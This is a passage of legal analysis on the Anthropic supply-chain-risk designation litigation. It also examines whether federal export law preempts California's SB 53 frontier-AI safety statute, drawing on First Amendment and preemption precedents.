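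The two judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy but disagreed about why the government had acted. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the department had known the company's views for years and had still included it in a $200 million contract award. It acted only after Anthropic refused a term that officials considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

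The D.C. Circuit's statute has its own less restrictive alternative test, which requires an agency head to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" before excluding a supplier. Congress wrote this condition for a federal official choosing among federal options, so it does not settle whether a state must consider measures that only the federal government can take.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, saying it was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit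 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

Neither court applied strict or intermediate scrutiny, because Anthropic's claim was retaliation. But the rulings suggest that courts defer most when the government is choosing its own suppliers. Katsas was reviewing such a choice by the military, while Lin was reviewing measures she considered an exercise of the government's power over the public at large. Safety duties and export controls both regulate private companies, so they are closer to what Lin reviewed. If she is right, a federal official who said export controls were enough, or were not, would need to show evidence. The June export letter gave no reasons, so a judge would have had even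 less to defer to than Lin did.

California could not claim the deference that Katsas showed, because that deference rests on the federal government's responsibility for defense. But the state could cite Lin if a developer offered an unsupported federal assurance that export controls make SB 53 unnecessary.

### Preemption by export law

A developer might do better to argue that federal export law preempts SB 53, which is a separate claim from arguing that export controls are a less restrictive alternative. In a preemption case, the court asks whether the state law conflicts with federal law or intrudes on a subject that Congress has reserved for itself. It does not consider the burden on speech or which law prevents more harm.

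The Supreme Court dealt with both a preemption claim and a First Amendment claim in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001). Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. A federal statute on cigarette advertising preempted the ban for cigarettes, so the Court did not need to decide whether that part was too broad. The statute did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, so the Court applied the *Central Hudson* test to the ban on advertising those products and struck it down because it restricted far more advertising than necessary.

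Export law probably does not preempt SB 53. ECRA expressly displaces state laws about taking part in foreign boycotts, but it has no similar clause for safety rules. A developer can also obey both laws. SB 53 lets it redact security-sensitive passages from a published report that would otherwise reveal controlled technology. The confidential summaries could cause a deemed export if a state employee who is a foreign national on a visa read controlled technical details in them, but California could assign the file to a U.S. citizen.

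The developer could argue, as in *Crosby*, that SB 53 undermines a federal goal by slowing American companies down. In *Crosby*, however, Congress had written a detailed sanctions policy for Burma, while ECRA does not address how companies should test their models. The developer could also cite *Garamendi* and say that the President has chosen a voluntary framework for frontier AI. But in *Garamendi* the President had made agreements with other countries. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a presidential memorandum seeking Texas's compliance with an international court's judgment could not override the state's criminal procedure.

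A narrower conflict is easier to imagine. If BIS properly ordered a developer to keep a technical detail from foreigners and California required the developer to publish it, the federal order would prevail, but the rest of SB 53 would stay in force.

Congress could preempt SB 53 outright, as the House draft proposes for three years, without tightening export controls in return or showing that they protect Californians as well as SB 53 does. A developer's win on preemption would therefore not show whether the fourth premise is true.

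Winning on preemption could also undercut the fifth. To show that export law leaves no room for SB 53, the developer would have to argue that only the federal government can make decisions about AI and foreign threats. A judge who agreed could hardly fault California for not imposing export controls itself.
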